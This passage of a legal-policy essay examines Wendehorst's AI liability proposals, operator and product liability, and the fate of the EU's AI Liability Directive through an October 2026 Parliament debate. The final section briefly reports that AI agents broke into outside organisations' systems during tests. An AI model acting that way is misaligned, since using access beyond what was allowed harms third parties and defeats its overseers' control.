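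Wendehorst can accept most of this. She agrees about new devices, and for highly automated cars she would let lawmakers shift the burden to the backend operator, which may well be the manufacturer. She disagrees mainly about cars that people still drive some of the time. For those cars, she could reply that keeper liability gives victims a simple claim, and that the keeper's insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer if the car was defective.

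Recent experience in Germany casts doubt on the second half of that reply. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste reported in May 2026 that insurers' claims against manufacturers often take a long time and fail for lack of proof, because software errors are hard to establish and insurers have limited access to the data. The research service expects costs to move increasingly from keepers and their insurers to manufacturers, but this will be difficult if insurers cannot prove their claims. In the meantime, keeper liability protects the victim but does not ensure that the party with the most control bears the cost.

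So far this affects few cars. Mercedes-Benz and BMW had approval for level 3 systems, which drive the car in certain situations but require a human to take over when asked. Both announced in early 2026 that they would stop offering them, citing high costs and low demand. The choice between keeper and backend operator may not matter much for a robotaxi fleet, because one company could be both. It would matter if a local bus company bought driverless shuttles and another company supplied the software. The German Act makes the bus company liable as keeper, while Wendehorst would allow lawmakers to make the software company liable instead.

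### Would operator liability leave too many defendants?

In a 2021 critique of the Expert Group's report, Bertolini and Episcopo argued that operator liability would make claims more complicated. Because the Product Liability Directive would continue to apply, someone injured by an autonomous car might have to choose between the manufacturer, a mobility service, a road manager, the owner and the person in the driving seat. This would raise the cost of litigation and discourage people with small claims from suing. Victims might also sue the owner simply because the owner was easier to reach, and the owner might lack the means to recover the money from the manufacturer.

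Wendehorst would prefer a single point of entry for claims, chosen separately for each technology. A device's operator may control it without being the best person to manage the cost of accidents.

Wendehorst's article answers much of this criticism. She wants the law to specify which operator is liable, and her proposal to use the vehicle register would give the victim of a driverless car one obvious defendant. For devices without a register, the producer would be liable by default, so the victim would again know whom to sue. A victim could still bring a separate claim for a defective product, but would not need to. This is better than the Expert Group's test of who had "more control", which victims might have to argue about in court.

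Wendehorst has a weaker answer to Bertolini and Episcopo's objection to treating high-risk and low-risk technology differently. They consider the distinction circular, because the Expert Group did not specify when harm is severe or frequent enough to count as high-risk. They add that there is often little data on the dangers of new technology, and that even a smart-home device could burn down a house and kill the guests. A list like Parliament's would at least tell people in advance which rules apply to them, but whoever draws it up would face the same lack of data.

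Bertolini and Episcopo would also keep legal personality available for some machines. A machine could be registered like a company, with minimum capital and insurance, and the businesses behind it could hold shares and divide the profits and losses. Victims could then sue one defendant with the money to compensate them. This would answer Wendehorst's objection that a machine may have no assets, but not her point that making the businesses that fund the machine liable is simpler.

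### Does the right person have a reason to be careful?

Economists are more concerned with how liability affects behaviour than with finding a convenient defendant. Li, Faure and Havu (2022) argue in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm* that AI will not operate fully autonomously in the foreseeable future, so the law still has to give the people along the value chain incentives to reduce accidents. Developers and users can prevent different accidents, and a rule that suits one group may be wrong for the other.

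People can reduce accidents by taking more care or by doing a risky activity less often, a distinction the economist Steven Shavell analysed in 1980. Fault liability mainly encourages care, because a court will ask whether someone drove safely but rarely whether the trip was worth making. Strict liability also gives people a reason to make fewer trips, since they pay for accidents that happen despite their care. This is the economic basis of Wendehorst's argument about the commuter and the weekly shopper.

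Her solution for new devices gives up some of that benefit. For example, a delivery company decides how many robots to send along a crowded pavement. If only the producer is strictly liable, the delivery company pays for accidents caused by its carelessness, but not for those that a carefully managed fleet causes because it is large. The producer could charge for each delivery, as with the cars, but if it sells the robots for a fixed price, the delivery company has little reason to use fewer of them.

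Other law-and-economics scholars have proposed a similar division, in which operators and victims bear the cost of their own negligence and manufacturers pay for accidents that involve no negligence. Wendehorst's scheme comes close, because she would keep fault liability for everyone. She also leaves open strict liability for professional frontend operators, though she does not say when it would be preferable.

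Li and colleagues suggest that a frontend operator's liability should depend on how much control the operator has, and that lawmakers can only determine this sector by sector. Wendehorst similarly uses a car's level of automation to decide who pays. Her article gives no equally established scale for delivery robots or medical software, so lawmakers would have to decide for each whether the user still has enough control to justify liability.

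A producer with the right incentives may still be hard to sue. Mayrhofer gives the example of a pedestrian injured by an autonomous machine while passing a construction site. The construction company is easy to find, but the manufacturer may be in another country. She would require commercial users to take reasonable steps to ensure that victims can enforce their claims against the manufacturer. A user who failed to do so would have to pay in the manufacturer's place, much like a guarantor, and could then seek repayment. Wendehorst's default rule offers some help if the manufacturer has a representative responsible for product safety, but Mayrhofer's proposal would also give the pedestrian a claim against the construction company if it had not taken those steps.

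## Judging the EU's directives by the article

On 28 September 2022, almost two years after Wendehorst's article, the European Commission proposed two directives together. The *AI Liability Directive* (2022) would have made it easier to prove a fault claim over AI, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. The other became Directive 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. Neither contains strict liability in Wendehorst's sense.

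### What Wendehorst expected

Wendehorst's explainer for the Ada Lovelace Institute came out shortly before the two proposals, when their details were still unknown. In it, Wendehorst gave five reasons for the EU to act:

- AI might leave injured people worse off than the victims of similar accidents without AI.
- The proposed AI Act gave individuals no right to damages. Liability rules could fill this gap and help to enforce the Act.
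- New rules would have symbolic value and could increase public trust.
- Businesses might otherwise face very different rules in each country.
- Other parts of the world often follow EU legislation, so the EU would gain influence by moving first.

Wendehorst found it somewhat paradoxical that some of the calls for AI liability rules came from people who worried about innovation rather than victims. They feared that national lawmakers and courts would be too strict.

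Wendehorst correctly expected a directive, which each Member State writes into its own law, rather than the directly applicable regulation that Parliament wanted. National tort laws differ greatly, and overriding them only for AI could have caused a lot of friction.

The explainer also described a gap in liability that the debate about accidents had neglected. Suppose a bank's flawed credit-scoring system refuses a customer a loan, and the customer has to sell their business below its market price. As with the robot lawnmower, courts do not generally treat the software like an employee, so a bank that bought the system from a recognised company and used it properly may owe nothing. Product liability does not cover the loss either, because the loss is purely economic.

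### How the AI Liability Directive would have worked

In a fault claim over AI, the victim has to prove that someone's carelessness affected what the AI did (its "output") and that the output caused the damage. The AI's opacity makes the first part particularly hard to prove. A victim may know that a company trained its robot on poor data and that the robot ran them over, but be unable to show that the data affected what the robot did.

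Under Article 3, a court could order the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose relevant evidence, even before the victim had sued. The victim first had to ask the provider or user for the evidence and present enough facts to make a claim plausible. The court could order only what was necessary and proportionate, and had to consider trade secrets. If a defendant disobeyed, the court would presume that it had breached the relevant duty of care.

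Article 4 dealt with the first link in the chain. The court would presume that the defendant's fault had led to the output if three conditions were met:

- The defendant had breached a duty of care directly intended to prevent this kind of damage.
- It was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the output.
- The output had caused the damage.

The Commission gave the example of someone who runs an AI system outside its permitted area and causes damage there. A court could reasonably link that breach to the damage, but not a mere failure to register the system with an authority.

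Against the provider of a high-risk system, the presumption of a causal link applied only if the provider had breached certain requirements in the AI Act, such as those on training data, human oversight and cybersecurity. If the system was not high-risk, the presumption applied only if the victim would find it excessively difficult to prove the link. Defendants could always rebut the presumption. In July 2024 the European Commission circulated a revised text, the *AI Liability Directive* (2024), which updated the references to match the final AI Act but kept this structure.

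The proposal avoided several faults that Wendehorst had found in Parliament's 2020 proposal. It did not presume that ordinary owners were careless. Even the presumption about the first link applied to private users only if they had materially interfered with the system's operation, or had failed to set its operating conditions when they were required and able to do so. It would not have applied to someone who bought a robot lawnmower and simply switched it on.

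It also left EU rules on transport liability untouched and allowed Member States to keep their own stricter rules, including strict liability for cars. This suited Wendehorst's wish to avoid a separate regime for AI-driven vehicles, but it did not harmonise the national rules, which she would have liked it to do.

The Directive covered any type of damage for which national law allowed a fault claim, including discrimination. Wendehorst would not object to this breadth, because the victim still had to show that someone had done something wrong, so a job applicant who was rejected fairly would have had no claim.

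The Directive covered AI advice more narrowly than Wendehorst proposed. The Commission excluded cases in which AI only gave information or advice and a human then made the decision, reasoning that the damage could be traced to the human and so AI made causation no harder to prove. The Directive would therefore not have helped a patient whose doctor followed a medical recommender's wrong diagnosis. Wendehorst wanted liability to reach such cases, subject to defences, and her reason still applies. If the doctor acted reasonably in trusting the system, tracing the damage to the doctor does not help the patient.

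A more basic limitation is that the Directive helped only people who could establish fault. The bank in the credit-scoring example would still owe nothing if it had chosen and monitored the software carefully.

### Why the Commission postponed strict liability

The Commission compared three options in its impact assessment:

1. Three measures to make proof easier for victims.
2. The same measures, plus harmonised strict liability and compulsory insurance for AI uses with a particular risk profile.
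3. The same measures first, followed by a review of whether strict liability was needed, possibly with compulsory insurance.

The Commission chose the third option, which scored highest in a comparison of effectiveness, efficiency, coherence and proportionality. Article 5 of the proposed AI Liability Directive set the review for five years after the deadline for national legislation, which was two years after the Directive's entry into force. If the Directive had entered into force in 2023, the review would have been due in 2030.

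The public consultation had drawn 233 responses from 21 Member States and from outside the EU. Citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions strongly supported both easing the burden of proof and strict liability with compulsory insurance. Most of the businesses that responded considered strict liability disproportionate. They, particularly the smaller ones, were more open to easing the burden of proof, but warned against shifting it completely. The European Commission reported that only larger businesses did not share the general preference for a limited strict liability regime. Both statements about strict liability can be true if most of the businesses that responded were large.

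The Commission justified waiting on the grounds that national legal traditions differ and that AI products that could endanger the life, health and property of the public at large were "not yet widely available". The second reason suggests that the Commission and Wendehorst had similar devices in mind and disagreed mainly about timing. Waiting would have produced better evidence, and the Commission planned a programme to collect data on incidents. But one of Wendehorst's arguments for strict liability is that it could build public trust in the mass roll-out of AI, which it cannot do if it is introduced afterwards.

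### The "small tweak" to product liability

Wendehorst's alternative to a separate strict liability regime is a "small tweak" to the 1985 Product Liability Directive. Someone hit by an AI-driven device would only have to show that the damage was of a type that the AI might have caused. For example, it would be enough to show that a cleaning robot had moved towards the victim, but not that the victim had stumbled over a robot that was switched off.

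Wendehorst writes that a separate regime might still be strategically wise, but mainly for its strong "symbolic" value. Yet she also expects it to increase public trust and make the market less divided. These are practical benefits, and both reappear among her five reasons in 2022.

Wendehorst does not explain whether the producer could avoid liability by proving that the robot was not defective. If so, the tweak would only reverse the burden of proof. If not, it would make producers strictly liable. Her description of it as "an element of strict liability" fits the second reading better.

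### What the new Product Liability Directive changes

Directive 2024/2853 does not contain this tweak, but it makes several changes that the article called for or that fit its argument. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers medically recognised damage to psychological health and the destruction or corruption of data. Manufacturers can be liable for defects that arise after the sale, for example from an update or the lack of a necessary security update. The Directive also excludes mere information, such as the content of an e-book, much as Wendehorst wanted to exclude the content of an online medical journal.

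The 2024 Product Liability Directive protects data more narrowly than Wendehorst would. Only natural persons can claim, and only for data they do not use professionally. The company in her example, which loses its customer records in the cloud, would get no compensation under the directive.

The victim must still prove the damage, a defect and the causal link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. Courts can order manufacturers to disclose evidence once a claim is plausible. They must presume a defect if:

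- the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence;
- the product breached a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of damage; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, courts must also presume causation. If technical complexity makes a defect or causation excessively difficult to prove, the victim need only show that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

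Philipp Hacker, a German law professor, objects that product liability is not truly strict. A product is defective only if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, so a court has to assess the product's safety before it can award compensation. Manufacturers also generally keep the defence that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect, though Member States may restrict it. The objection fits Wendehorst's classification of product liability as defect liability. The new presumptions bring product liability closer to strict liability, but a manufacturer is still not liable if it proves that its product was safe enough.

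### A cleaning robot knocks down a passer-by

An example makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a large cleaning robot in a railway station suddenly turns and knocks down a woman, who breaks her wrist. Cameras recorded the collision, but nobody can explain why the robot turned. The cleaning company had not installed the latest software update.

| Legal basis | Likely defendant | What she must prove besides her injury | Does she win if nobody was careless and the robot was not defective? |
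|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fault rules | Cleaning company | Carelessness, and that it led to the collision | No |
| AI Liability Directive | Cleaning company | Breach of a relevant duty, a reasonable likelihood that it influenced the robot, and that the robot's movement injured her | No |
| Directive 2024/2853 | Manufacturer | A defect and causation, with the help of presumptions | No |
| Wendehorst's tweak | Manufacturer | That the robot moved towards her, so the AI might have caused the injury | Yes, unless the manufacturer may disprove a defect |
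| Full strict liability | Producer or backend operator | That the robot's operation caused the injury | Yes |

Under ordinary fault rules, she can show that the company missed the update, but probably not that the update would have prevented the turn. Under the AI Liability Directive, the court would have presumed that the missed update caused the turn if installing updates was a duty meant to prevent such accidents and the failure was reasonably likely to have influenced the robot. The company could have rebutted this by showing, for instance, that the update only changed the battery display. The presumption would not have helped her if the company had installed the update and taken every other precaution.

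Directive 2024/2853 allows a pedestrian hit by a robot to sue the manufacturer without showing that anyone was careless. A court might well regard the robot's sudden turn into her as an obvious malfunction and presume a defect. But suppose the manufacturer's data show that the robot had swerved to avoid a small child. The manufacturer could then argue that the robot behaved as safely as anyone could expect. She would probably lose, although her injuries are the same. Under full strict liability she would win, because it would not matter why the robot turned.

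Wendehorst's proposed change would put an injured person in nearly the same position as full strict liability would, if the manufacturer could not escape liability by disproving a defect. Neither would help someone who stumbled over a switched-off robot, because that risk does not come from the AI. This supports Wendehorst's view that a separate regime would add little beyond its symbolic value.

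The view is less convincing if the robot breaks a shop window instead. Product liability law does not cover damage to property that the owner uses exclusively for business. A small change to the rules of proof would leave this limit in place, so the shopkeeper would still have no claim. A separate strict liability regime could cover the window. To get the same result from product liability, lawmakers would have to make a larger change to who can claim and for what.

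### The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive

The Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it intended to withdraw the AI Liability Directive. It approved the withdrawal on 16 July and published it in the EU's Official Journal on 6 October, according to the Council of the European Union's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025). The annex to the Commission's work programme, *Anhang zum Arbeitsprogramm der Europäischen Kommission für 2025* (2025), gives the official reason as "no foreseeable agreement" and states that the Commission would assess whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach.

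This was a prediction, since neither Parliament nor the Council, which represents the national governments, had voted on the text. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a page that tracks the file, records only preliminary discussions in the Council. Poland, which chaired the Council in early 2025, had wanted to continue. In Parliament, the Legal Affairs Committee had waited for the AI Act and then for an additional study by Hacker. Hacker's study, published in September 2024, proposed extending the Directive to general-purpose AI and other software, discussed a mix of fault-based and strict liability, and recommended turning the Directive into a regulation on software liability.

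The prediction was nevertheless plausible. Parliament's Internal Market Committee at first voted to continue working on liability rules, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). By May 2025 the committee considered the Directive premature and unnecessary and called for its rejection. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), American opposition may have influenced the Commission, but the proposal's prospects were already poor.

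In December 2025 the Legal Affairs Committee voted by a large majority not to sue the Commission over the withdrawal. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*, attributed the result to firm opposition from the centre-right and to progressive members who did not want to harm their case in another lawsuit.

National tort law therefore still governs fault claims over AI, as Baker McKenzie (2026) noted. Product liability also depends partly on national lawmakers, who have until 9 December 2026 to write the new Directive into national law. If a country misses the deadline, victims there cannot simply rely on the Directive against a private manufacturer, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

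### The dispute in October 2026

After AI agents got into the systems of outside organisations during tests, Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules in a European Parliament debate on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that a manufacturer is liable if its phone charger explodes, and that AI companies should meet the same standard. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that she wants a liability act that also covers the development and testing of AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had suggested a similar idea for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

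Shortly before, Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, had argued in an interview that fines can punish violations of the Act but do not compensate victims.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act and European developers are falling behind American and Chinese competitors. Commissioner Jozef Síkela said the Commission had supported the Directive but met "a big reluctance by the Council", as Soares reported in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (2026). He added that the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive already cover certain aspects of liability.

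Benifei's point about fines is sound. Wendehorst had made a similar one in 2022, when she noted that the proposed AI Act gave individuals no right to damages. Kokalari's concern about competitiveness is a reason to keep liability narrow, as Wendehorst also wanted, but it does not show that victims can already get compensation.

The new Product Liability Directive already treats AI software much like a charger, which weakens Van Sparrentak's comparison between the two. However, the Directive gives companies no claim, so it would not help an organisation whose systems an agent had damaged. It also applies only to products put on the market or into service, which probably excludes a model that its developer is still testing.

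Reviving the 2022 text would only partly close this gap. Companies could have brought claims under it, and it covered any damage that national law compensates. But they would still have had to prove that the developer was at fault, and article 3 would have given them access to evidence only if the model counted as a high-risk system. If Parliament wants developers to pay for damage their agents cause even when the developers took every reasonable precaution, it will need the strict liability that the Commission postponed in 2022.
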